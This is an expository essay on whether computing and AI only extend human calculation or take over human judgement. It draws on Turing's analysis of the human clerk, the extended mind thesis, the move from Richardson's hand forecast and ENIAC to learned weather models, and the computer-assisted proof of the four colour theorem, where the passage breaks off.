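# Does AI Only Extend Human Calculation, or Does It Replace Human Judgement?

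## What it means to calculate, to judge and to delegate

Computers took over work that people did with pencil and paper, and the founding theory of computing describes the machine as a mechanical copy of a person doing sums. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks people normally do by thinking, has reopened the question of how far that theory applies. Some people hold that today's systems still only calculate, though very fast. Others hold that the work itself has changed, and that people who rely on these systems hand over decisions, which they never handed to a calculator.

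On the continuity view, machine computation is the same kind of thing as calculation by hand and differs only in speed and scale. On the change-of-kind view, capable enough systems change what the work is, what people know from it, or who decides. Someone who holds the change-of-kind view can accept one of these changes and deny the others.

Calculation here means reaching a result by following fixed rules that need no insight at any step. Judgement means deciding what matters, which rule or method applies, and what to do when the rules do not settle the question. The term also has narrower senses. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts judgement with reckoning, and economists contrast it with prediction. Delegation means letting another person or a system settle a matter on one's behalf, whether or not one can take the matter back.

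The distinction between mechanical work and reasoning predates electronic computers. In 1842 the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea described the Analytical Engine, a calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Menabrea's memoir, which Ada Lovelace translated and annotated (Menabrea and Lovelace, *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*), opens by dividing mathematical work into a mechanical part, which a machine can carry out because that part follows fixed laws, and a part that requires reasoning.

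### Turing's clerk

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing set out to show that no general procedure can determine, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. To do that he had to define "procedure", and he based his definition on how a person calculates. "Computer" was then a job title. Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* recounts that human computers had been producing navigational tables and accounts since the 1600s, and that NASA still relied on them for its early space missions.

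Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, analysed how a clerk calculates by hand. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, though a single long strip would work as well as a page. There are finitely many symbols, because among infinitely many some would differ too little to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, so nobody sees at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk's relevant "states of mind" are also finite, for the same reason as the symbols. Every operation breaks down into steps that change at most one symbol or shift attention a limited distance, and a step may also change the state of mind. The symbols the clerk sees and the clerk's current state of mind determine the next step.

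A machine can then do the work of the clerk. It has one internal configuration for each of the clerk's states of mind and a tape in place of the paper, and it computes the same sequence of figures.

"State of mind" seems the weakest part of this argument, and Turing offered a version without it. Suppose the clerk does one step, leaves the desk and forgets everything. He must leave a note that lets him carry out the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then determine the whole course of the work, regardless of what goes on in anyone's head. The comparison between clerk and machine also holds in reverse, since a person can work through any Turing machine's program without insight, intuition or ingenuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* puts it.

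This does not prove that all calculation fits the pattern, and Turing conceded that such arguments are fundamentally appeals to intuition. But the logician Emil Post independently arrived at nearly the same picture, in which a worker marks and erases boxes under a fixed set of directions. Post called the general claim a working hypothesis and wanted people to keep testing it. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints both accounts.

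### One multiplication, done twice

Digital computers existed by 1950, and *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explained them as machines meant to carry out any operation a human computer could. The human computer follows a book of rules, has no authority to deviate from it, and gets a new book for each new job. The machine's store replaces the human computer's paper and also holds the rules, its executive unit performs the individual operations, and its control keeps them in the right order. To program the machine for a complex operation, a programmer asks a human computer how he does it and translates the answer into instructions.

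Multiplying 47 by 36 shows how close the match is.

| Step | Clerk with paper | Machine with a store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 6 = 42; writes 2, carries 4 | Multiplies the digits 7 and 6; puts 2 in the first row and 4 in a carry position |
| 2 | 4 × 6 = 24, plus 4 is 28; the row reads 282 | Multiplies 4 and 6, adds the carry; the first row holds 282 |
| 3 | Starts a new row one place to the left; 7 × 3 = 21; writes 1, carries 2 | Shifts one position; multiplies 7 and 3; puts 1 in the second row and 2 in the carry position |
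| 4 | 4 × 3 = 12, plus 2 is 14; the row reads 1410 | Multiplies 4 and 3, adds the carry; the second row holds 1410 |
| 5 | Adds 282 and 1410; writes 1692 | Adds the two rows; stores 1692 |

A cruder program would also work. Turing's sample instructions include one that adds the number in one position to the number in another, and one that jumps to a different instruction when a position contains 0. The program starts a running total at 0 and a counter at 36, then keeps adding 47 to the total and subtracting 1 from the counter until the counter reaches 0. After 36 rounds the total is 1692. A clerk could do this too, but it would be needlessly slow by hand, while for a machine it is reasonable. So even in this tiny case, speed not only saves time but also changes which methods are worth choosing. Somebody still has to choose the method, and somebody has already decided that the problem (counting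 the bottles in 36 crates of 47, say) calls for multiplication.

### The continuity view at its strongest

Turing argued that digital computers are universal, meaning that, speed and storage aside, any one of them can do the work of any other with the right program. A language model is a program that runs on ordinary digital computers and produces text piece by piece, using a very large set of numbers that its makers adjusted by training it on existing text. A clerk with those numbers written out and enough paper could therefore produce the same text by elementary arithmetic. Language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, but this changes little, since Turing already allowed for computers whose instructions include the throw of a die. A model with a hundred billion numbers needs roughly two hundred billion operations for each piece of text, which would take the clerk more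 than six thousand years at one operation a second. On the continuity view, the clerk and the computer differ here only in speed.

Lovelace gave the most famous statement of the view that machines only extend human calculation. In her notes to Menabrea's memoir, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it does what people know how to order it to do, and helps them use what they already know. On this view, any judgement that seems to be in the output came from whoever gave the orders.

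Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time. He thought that people who find this impossible assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. He was right that this assumption is false, but his reply does little to weaken the objection, because a long sum can also surprise the person who set it up, and nobody thinks the sum made a decision.

The historical record supports the same view. Scientific American notes that NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber its human computers of the 1960s. When machines made arithmetic easy, new problems came within reach, and people were needed to frame them. The record is weaker evidence about the future. Work grew because people had to devise the machines' methods, and the forecast that it will keep growing holds only while they still have to.

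### A notebook as part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers take continuity further by arguing that thinking can happen partly outside the head. They observe that when someone multiplies on paper, the brain performs some of the operations and the rest are done with the marks on the page. Players of the computer game Tetris can rotate a falling shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the button press, but need about 1,000 to rotate it in their heads. They often rotate it on the screen to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers propose a rule of parity, under which a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when it happens elsewhere.

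Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, while Otto has to look it up. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed this before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* reports that theorists of embedded cognition reject this conclusion and regard the notebook as part of Otto's surroundings.

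If Clark and Chalmers are right, a language model might extend the mind just as Otto's notebook does. Clark's later *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) leans towards this view, arguing that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature. But in the original argument, Otto's use of the notebook meets four conditions: he consults it constantly, can access it easily, automatically endorses what he finds, and consciously endorsed each entry in the past. A heavy user of a chatbot may meet all of these except the last, since nobody has previously endorsed a sentence the model has just produced. Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt that the last condition is essential. Automatic endorsement raises a more serious problem, because Otto wrote his entries himself, while a chatbot user who automatically endorses the model's answers is accepting text that they neither wrote nor checked.

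Other writers on minds and tools have noticed this tension. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the word "midtended" for work with generative AI, which it places between creation that a person directs from within and the ordinary use of outside aids. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) starts from extended cognition but warns that such systems may leave students doing less of their own thinking. In a forum discussion of AI for the board game Go, ashe vazquez nunez counts personal notes and flashcards as parts of an extended mind but regards reliance on Go programs as meaningfully different.

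### The change-of-kind view

Turing also supplies the best premise for the change-of-kind view. He wrote in 1950 that the aim in ordinary computing is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, but that the teacher of a learning machine may have little idea of its inner workings, even when he can partly predict its behaviour. Modern language models are learning machines in this sense. People choose the training material and the training procedure, but no one writes down the rules by which the model answers, and no one could get them by asking a clerk how he does the work. Lovelace's remark assumes that people know how to order the machine to produce the result.

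Turing's 1936 paper also sketches what might happen to judgement. It describes "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator chooses how to go on. In a footnote, Turing explained how a machine could do without the operator when the task is to find proofs. If every choice is between 0 and 1, each proof corresponds to a string of choices, and each string can be turned into a number by putting a 1 in front and reading it in binary. The choices 1, 0, 1, for example, give proof 13. The machine then tries proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on. This removes the need for a chooser in principle, but fifty choices already make more than a quadrillion strings, so a sense of which choice to try was still very useful. In 1950 Turing wrote that such choices separate "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", even when both reason soundly. A system that learned to choose well would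 be taking over judgement, in the sense of picking the method, even though each of its steps was calculation.

In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues test the comparison between language models and pocket calculators in education by dividing any use of a tool into input, transformation and output. When friends split a bill, a calculator does the division, but the friends have to decide which items belong in the total and whether division is the right operation. A language model can propose how to frame the problem, work it through and interpret the answer, so a student can hand over all three stages to one tool. Its answers also look finished and take more work to check than a calculator's, because a language model can respond to a well-put question with a fluent error, while a calculator given correct inputs returns a correct result.

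So far, classroom results do not clearly distinguish calculators from language models. Pooled studies found that calculators maintained or slightly improved mathematical learning, and Voinea and colleagues report mostly positive pooled results for language models too, though from trials that often lasted only weeks. The analogy fails because people can delegate a wider range of work to a language model, but it remains quite accurate for someone who asks a model only to correct spelling.

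Defenders of continuity may answer that the model only does arithmetic. That is true of its parts, but inferring the limits of the whole from the nature of its parts is a fallacy of composition. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It*, compares the claim to saying that humans are "just biochemistry". A string of 1s and 0s can encode a photograph of flowers without the photograph being about numbers. Lovelace made much the same point in 1843, when she called it an error to suppose that an engine that prints numbers must have merely numerical processes. This argument removes a bad reason for thinking that a machine cannot judge, but it does not show that any particular machine does judge.

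### Who makes the decision

The discussion so far does not settle who decides, because the kind of process does not determine where the decision is made. For example, Turing's clerk is human but decides nothing.

Suppose two supermarkets use the same program to forecast how much bread they will sell the next day. In the first, the manager reads the forecast at closing time, remembers that there is a street festival in the morning, and doubles the order. The reasoning is automated, because a machine carries out inferential steps, but the manager keeps the decision. In the second, the program sends its order to the bakery at two in the morning, and the loaves are in the oven before anyone is awake. The program does the same arithmetic in both shops, but the second arrangement replaces judgement because no person makes the decision or could effectively change it. The owner can still switch the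 system off next week, so the delegation as a whole is revocable even though no single night's order is.

Some shops are in between. A manager who approves four hundred such orders in ten minutes provides human review, a person's check of a machine's output before it takes effect, but only nominally. On paper, that shop has the same human review as the one where the manager doubled the order.

### Four questions

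Four questions bring these differences out in any particular case.

1. Who chose the method? For 47 × 36 it was whoever wrote the rule book. For a system that learns, people chose how to train it, and the method it then follows may be one that nobody picked or can state.
2. Who can check the result? Dividing 1692 by 36 gives back 47, so a schoolchild can check the product without repeating the multiplication. Where no such short cut exists, a person must follow the steps, trust another machine, or wait and see.
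3. Who sets the aims? A forecast of bread sales leaves open whether empty shelves at six o'clock are worse than a skip full of stale loaves. Someone has to weigh the one against the other, or else a setting in the program does it by default.
4. Who can overrule the result, and who answers for it? These can come apart. The manager who signs four hundred orders in ten minutes will take the blame for a bad one, though she had about a second and a half in which to stop it.

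## Weather forecasting: from hand calculation to learned models

During the First World War, forecasters at Britain's Meteorological Office matched the day's weather with patterns in past records, as the Met Office recounts in *Celebrating Lewis Fry Richardson and his legacy*. Lewis Fry Richardson, a mathematician who had joined the Office in 1913, thought this a poor method. In a passage the meteorologist Peter Lynch quotes in *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling*, Richardson objected that the compilers of the Nautical Almanac predict the positions of the planets very accurately without assuming that the planets will ever return to an earlier arrangement. They calculate from laws, and Richardson wanted forecasters to do the same.

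Richardson turned equations that were already known into arithmetic. In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes had described the state of the air by seven quantities (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of the wind) and named seven equations that connect them. He could not solve the equations numerically, so he planned to work with charts.

### A forecast by hand

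Richardson laid a grid over the map, with squares about 200 kilometres on a side and five layers of air above them. The squares alternated like those of a chessboard, with pressures in one colour and winds in the other. A person with a pencil subtracts the pressure in one square from the pressure in another nearby to find how steeply it changes between them. The person uses this difference to calculate the force on the air and the resulting change in the wind, then uses the winds to calculate how much air enters and leaves each column. More air in a column means higher pressure at the bottom. The person now has numbers for a few hours later and can repeat the steps.

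Richardson tested the scheme in France, where he drove an ambulance near the front and worked on a heap of hay in a cold billet. He started from the weather at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910 and calculated the changes over six hours at two points in central Europe, filling in 23 printed forms. He wrote that it took him "the best part of six weeks". Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, doubts that these were ordinary working weeks. Richardson estimated that 32 practised people, each ten times as fast as himself, could do the job in three hours. By that estimate, he would have needed 960 hours alone, which is nearly six weeks of working day and night. Lynch thinks he more likely spent ten hours a week on it for about two years.

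The calculation gave a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but the measured pressure hardly changed. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa.

A small error in the winds can produce a pressure rise as large as Richardson's 145 hPa. If air enters one side of a 200-kilometre column just one metre per second faster than it leaves the other side, at every height, the pressure at the bottom rises by more than 100 hPa in six hours. In the real atmosphere, winds and pressures stay close to a balance that prevents such pile-ups. Richardson's starting values were out of balance, which set off large, fast waves in his equations, and he mistook the steep beginning of a wave for a trend. He himself traced the error to the initial winds and suggested smoothing the data. Lynch later programmed a computer to follow Richardson's method and got 145 hPa again. When he filtered the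 starting data to restore the balance and changed nothing else, the rise shrank to less than 1 hPa.

Richardson's arithmetic was sound, but he had no way of telling that his data were unfit for it. A clerk who filled in the 23 forms correctly would have seen no sign of the problem on them.

Richardson also imagined a vast theatre full of human computers, each working on the weather of one patch of the globe. He estimated that it would need 64,000 people, 32 for each of 2,000 columns of air, leaving out much of the tropics because he thought the weather there was often known in advance. Lynch found that this figure covers only one hemisphere. Richardson's grid has 128 squares around each parallel and 100 from pole to pole, which makes 12,800 squares, or 6,400 pairs. At 32 people per pair, the theatre would need 204,800 people just to keep pace with the weather, and more than a million to work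 five times faster and produce a forecast worth issuing.

Richardson's forecast would still have failed because of a mathematical limit nobody knew of until 1928. The time step must be short enough that the fastest wave crosses no more than about one grid interval in a single step. At 300 metres per second, a wave crosses a 200-kilometre interval in about eleven minutes, but Richardson had planned three-hour steps. Over repeated steps, the errors would have grown until they swamped the forecast.

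### The ENIAC forecasts

The first computer forecasts came in 1950 from ENIAC, a thirty-ton electronic machine at a US Army laboratory in Maryland. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, describe four of them, each covering 24 hours. Jule Charney, a meteorologist, had found a way to simplify the equations that removed the fast waves altogether, and with them the need for very short steps. For a single layer of air, the simplified system comes down to one equation:

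d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has because the Earth turns. Their sum stays constant as a parcel of air moves. When air in the northern hemisphere drifts north, f increases, so ζ must decrease.

The team applied this to the air at 500 hPa, the level with roughly half the atmosphere's weight above it, using a grid of 15 by 18 intervals, each 736 kilometres long. At each step the machine calculated how the wind was carrying the air's spin and how fast the height of the 500 hPa surface was changing at each point, then used that rate to calculate the heights at the next step. The team started with one-hour steps, then moved to two and three hours because the longer steps gave practically identical forecasts.

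ENIAC took about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast, and much of that time was spent sorting and feeding punched cards. The four forecasts together used about 100,000 cards and a million multiplications and divisions. John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the project, estimated that one person would have needed five years to do the same by hand. In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch (2008) describes rebuilding the program from the original paper and running the main part of a forecast on a laptop in about 0.03 seconds.

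The four forecasts varied in quality. The one for 5 January 1949 put a large storm over the United States in the wrong place, while those for 30 and 31 January correctly predicted several big changes over Europe. Lynch compared all four with the assumption that the weather would stay as it was. Their average error was no better overall, but three scored substantially better on the slopes of the pressure pattern, which matter more for the wind.

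The ENIAC forecast is the clearest example supporting the continuity view. ENIAC used the same procedure as Richardson. It took differences between neighbouring points, worked out a rate of change, moved forward a step and repeated. Charney later told the US National Academy of Sciences that the 24 hours of running time was "purely a technological problem", and within two years his group's own computer did the same forecast in five minutes.

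Speed affected the choice of method, as it did in multiplying 47 by 36. Charney and colleagues did not recommend their way of solving the equation for hand computation. But people chose the equation, the grid and the steps, and could give a physical or mathematical reason for each choice.

### Frigg and Reiss against Humphreys

Philosophers have argued over whether such calculations change anything besides speed. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, hold that computer simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems". In their view, scientists use computers instead of paper and pencil to solve a model's equations, and the hard questions about models are the same as before.

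Frigg and Reiss illustrate this with a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. With the hinge locked, it is an ordinary pendulum, and a formula can describe its motion. No such formula is available when the hinge is free, so a computer has to work out the motion step by step. Yet the symbol for the hinge's angle still stands for that angle. They argue that finding a formula for the free pendulum would advance mathematics but would not change how the equation relates to the world.

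Frigg and Reiss also separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, which they regard as purely mathematical. The second is whether the equations represent the world well, which arises for every model, including those solved by hand. The philosopher Eric Winsberg replies that practitioners cannot separate these questions, because they can only test the equations and computing methods together against known facts. Frigg and Reiss partly agree. When a model with an exact solution fails, its assumptions must be at fault, but when a computed model fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the computing or both. A computed model may also succeed because two errors cancel out. Frigg and Reiss accept that this problem is new to scientific modelling, though philosophers had already encountered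 its general form.

The ENIAC team blamed the bad forecast for 5 January largely on a grid too coarse for the storm. They concluded that the resulting errors were too large for them to say anything definite about the equation's own faults.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, thinks that Frigg and Reiss have missed the main point, which is that these methods "push humans away from the centre" of knowing things. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to it, and essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group can in practice go through every step between the model and its output.

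He distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science done at least partly by machines, from an automated scenario, in which machines do all of it. He limits his argument to the hybrid scenario, where scientists must design their methods to suit both the computer and the people who use the results. He answers the pendulum example by arguing that an exact formula would make a difference, because it would remove the opacity between the model and its application. He also objects to arguing from what people could work out "in principle"; a weather forecast that arrives after the weather is useless, even if its equations are sound.

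Frigg and Reiss are right about meaning, because "pressure" meant the same on Richardson's forms as it does in a computer, and nothing in Humphreys's reply shows otherwise. Their separation of the two questions is also more defensible than Winsberg allows. Ninety years after Richardson's forecast, Lynch separated them by keeping Richardson's method and changing the data. He also points out that anyone can rerun the ENIAC forecasts on a finer grid to see how much of the error came from the coarse grid.

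Humphreys is right about checking, but opacity predates electronics. As digressionsimpressions recounts in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, the human computers who made mathematical tables in revolutionary France each knew only their own step, though a leading mathematician could in principle check the whole. The ENIAC forecasts were much like this, since sixty people could have repeated von Neumann's five years of work in about a month. Nobody could have followed the whole calculation in Richardson's theatre of 204,800 people, because volume makes a process opaque in this way whether people or machines perform the steps.

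No one could carry out such a check on a whole present-day physical model, but a scientist can still pick out one step, say which law it comes from, and work it by hand for a single point on the grid. Humphreys has therefore shown that people can verify less of the calculation and have to rely on partial checks and past performance. He has not shown that the machine does anything other than calculate, or that people have stopped deciding how it should calculate.

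### Rules that nobody wrote

Learned weather models predict the weather using patterns from past data instead of solving the physical equations at each step. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in the early 2020s, and AIFS, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs, are neural networks, programs that rely on a very large set of numbers, as language models do. In training, a computer feeds the network the state of the atmosphere at some moment in the past, compares its output with the actual state a few hours later, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. For the second version of its ensemble AIFS, which produces many forecasts at once, ECMWF repeats this 300,000 times on weather from 1979 to 2022, then 7,900 times on recent data from its own forecasting system. To make a ten-day forecast, the computer gives the trained network today's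 weather, takes the output for six hours later and feeds it back in, for a total of 40 rounds.

The figures below for ECMWF's two models come from *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of forecasting systems, supported by the World Meteorological Organization.

| Forecast | Where the rule comes from | Grid spacing | Layers | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson's plan | Physical laws | 200 km | 5 | 3 hours |
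| ENIAC, 1950 | One simplified physical law | 736 km | 1 | 1 to 3 hours |
| ECMWF's physical model | Physical laws, with approximations | 0.08 degrees, about 9 km | 137 | 7.5 minutes |
| ECMWF's learned model | Training on past weather | 0.25 degrees, about 28 km | 13 | 6 hours |

The learned model covers six hours in one step, while the physical model takes 48. No physicist could have written down a rule for a six-hour step.

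McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared the systems on 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024, chosen because many of the learned models had trained only on data up to 2022. They measured errors in the temperature about halfway up the atmosphere. Weather services in Canada, Japan and the United States had built models directly on GraphCast's design. These did about as well as ECMWF's physical model, which is the best physical model when each centre starts from its own data. ECMWF's learned model did better than all of them.

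These scores make the learned models look somewhat better than they are, because most of their makers trained them to reduce squared error, which the test also measures. If 10 millimetres of rain fall on one town and none on the next, a forecast that puts the rain on the wrong town is off by 10 in both places, and the squared errors add up to 200. A forecast of no rain anywhere scores 100, and one of 5 millimetres for each town scores only 50. A network trained on this measure therefore tends to produce blurred weather when it cannot place a storm exactly. By the tenth day, all the learned models in the comparison had too little wind energy in features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. The Chinese model, which had the lowest errors after the seventh day, also had the blurriest winds.

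For this reason, somebody has to decide what a good forecast is. When ECMWF upgraded AIFS in May 2026, the new version of its single-forecast model blurred the weather less but scored slightly worse on the standard measures. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still judged the new version more useful.

A fault in the first year of AIFS shows how a rule learned in training can go wrong. Blobs of rain, which ECMWF (2026) called "Rain Pox", appeared in forecasts far from any real weather system. AIFS had learned a link between soil moisture and rainfall that has no physical basis. The link did no obvious harm until an update to ECMWF's physical model, which supplies the starting data, changed the soil moisture values. Staff corrected the starting data and retrained the network. They have also added some limits by hand, such as a rule against negative amounts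 of rain.

Richardson could trace his error to the initial winds because he knew what every number on his forms stood for. ECMWF's staff knew what went into AIFS and what came out, but nobody had assigned a meaning to the numbers in between. Forecasters can still check whether its forecasts match the weather, which is one of Frigg and Reiss's two questions. The other, whether the computed answer is close to the true solution of the equations, does not apply because the network was not supposed to solve any particular set of equations. A physical model is opaque because it has too many steps to follow, whereas in a learned model a person may be unable to explain even one step. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues report, however, that researchers have begun to find representations of particular weather patterns inside such networks.

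The continuity view still holds as a claim about the process, since Turing's clerk could work through the network's arithmetic just as he could a language model's. Physical models are not deduced purely from laws either, since their builders also adjust them to fit observations. Most learned models also depend on physics indirectly. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) points out that they train on data from physical models, mainly reconstructions of past weather. That dependence may not last, since *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) cites a June 2026 version of AIFS that forecasts from observations alone.

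Richardson's clerk applied rules that someone had derived from physics and could defend, whereas a learned model derives its rule from past weather. The map-matching that Richardson rejected also relied on past weather, but his objection no longer holds in full, because a network applies a general rule to new weather and does not need to find an old map that resembles today's. The 2024 results show that this works. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find relationships in the records too subtle for a person to extract. Forecasters before Richardson relied on experience and memory, and could not have written down much of what they knew as rules. Learned models now do by calculation something close to what people once called a forecaster's judgement.

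### What forecasters still add

Hurricane forecasts are the best test of what people contribute, because staff at the National Hurricane Center write an official forecast after looking at many models, and the center later compares its errors with those of the models. In 2025, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms most accurately and the official forecast came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The official forecast also beat the corrected average of physical models that forecasters had relied on most.

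The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* quotes the Center's finding that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the Center's expert track forecasts between 12 and 72 hours ahead. DeepMind's lead over the main US physical model was much larger. At five days, the physical model missed by about 360 nautical miles (670 kilometres) and DeepMind's by 165 (about 300 kilometres), according to preliminary figures that heise online reported in *AI beats meteorologists*.

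DeepMind's model has kept its lead beyond one season, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that, up to 6 September 2026, the model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast and all other publicly available models across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined.

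The National Weather Service describes 2025 as a season of experimentation in which the Center's forecasters tested AI models and began to use them as guidance. The figures above therefore do not compare people working alone with machines working alone. The official forecast was partly a judgement about how far to trust the new model. Forecasters would have done slightly better on average if they had copied its tracks, but they could not have known this in June, when the model had no record in live use. Now that it has one, forecasters need a good reason to depart from its track.

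Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, shows that forecasters can predict a storm's track well even when the models disagree. The winds steering the storm were weak, and the models gave widely different tracks. NOAA, the agency that includes the Weather Service, reports that the official forecast was more accurate than nearly all of them, with an average five-day error about half that of recent years. Four days before landfall, the forecasters predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and their track was only 11 nautical miles off. DeepMind's model did as well as the official forecast or slightly better.

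A tropical storm's strength is harder to predict than its position. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that the Center's intensity forecasts were less accurate in 2025, a season with three Category 5 hurricanes. Many learned models also underestimate the strength of tropical storms, and the global ones produce only some of the quantities a weather service needs. Several services therefore now run hybrids, in which a learned model guides the large-scale pattern and a physical model adds the detail. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that the Canadian and British hybrids came close to the accuracy of ECMWF's physical model while keeping realistic small-scale weather.

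Much of the human work has moved from making individual forecasts to building and testing the systems that make them. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) describes changes in who develops models, how people verify them and how they maintain trust. Forecasters also take part in the testing. Those at the German weather service judged the output of its learned model AICON (*AICON*, 2026), and the WP-MIP project plans to have working meteorologists assess rainfall forecasts without knowing which model produced them.

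Public authorities still issue hurricane warnings. The National Hurricane Center issues them for the coasts of the United States, and Jamaica's own authorities issued the country's warning for Melissa. The decision takes more than a forecast of the storm's track, because even the best forecast has a typical error of 300 kilometres five days ahead, which leaves a long stretch of coast that might be hit. Officials must weigh the risk of moving people for a storm that may miss them against the risk of moving them too late.

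## The four colour theorem: a proof too long to check by hand

Mathematicians cannot test a claim about infinitely many cases the way forecasters test a forecast against the next day's weather, so they check the proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four colour theorem using a computer calculation too long for anyone to check by hand. Mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what this changed.

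The four colour theorem states that four colours are always enough to colour a map on a flat surface so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour, and every country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie suggested the theorem in 1852, after colouring a map of the counties of England.

Appel and Haken recall that many amateurs thought they had proved the theorem by showing that five countries cannot all border one another. This is not enough, because a map might need five colours even if no five of its countries all border one another. Likewise, a map of one country ringed by five others needs four colours, although no four of those six countries all border one another.

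### The smallest counterexample

Appel and Haken followed a plan that the London barrister Alfred Kempe published in 1879. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries, and four colours are enough for any map with fewer countries than that one. Kempe set out to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contained a country with three neighbours. If we give that country's land to one of the neighbours, the new map is smaller, so we can colour it with four colours. When we put the country back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves the fourth for the country itself. The original map therefore didn't need five colours.

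A country with four neighbours may have all four colours around it, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order. The red neighbour belongs to a chain made up of every country that can be reached from it through red and green countries alone. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the chain from the blue neighbour frees blue.

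Kempe also proved that every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours, and thought two swaps would settle the case of five. In 1890, after the proof had stood for 11 years, Percy Heawood showed that it was faulty because the two swaps can interfere with each other.

An arrangement of countries, or configuration, is reducible if an argument like Kempe's shows that it cannot occur in the smallest counterexample. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. To prove the theorem, it is enough to find an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible. Mathematicians could not show that a single country with five neighbours was reducible, so they looked for larger configurations to replace it.

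The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch devised a way to find unavoidable sets, which Haken later named discharging. The method gives each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. The proof only needs to consider maps where exactly three countries meet at each corner, and on these maps the charges add up to 12. A football, for example, has 12 pentagons with a charge of 1 each and 20 hexagons with a charge of 0. Moving charge between countries does not change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge.

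Each country with five neighbours now transfers a fifth of a unit of charge to each neighbour that has seven or more. (Kempe had already dealt with countries that have fewer than five.) If a country with five neighbours still has charge left, it must border a country with five or six. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1, so it needs transfers from six of them to become positive, and two of those six must border each other. Countries with eight or more neighbours can never receive enough to become positive. Every such map therefore contains either two adjacent countries with five neighbours each, or one with five next to one with six. These two configurations are unavoidable but not reducible, so they don't show that the map can be coloured with four colours. Appel and Haken needed 487 rules for moving charge before every configuration on their list was reducible.

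### The division of labour

To test a configuration, the computer considered every way of colouring the ring of countries around it. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, illustrates this with four countries inside a ring of six. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of them extend directly to the countries inside, and the other 15 extend after colour swaps like Kempe's. A ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

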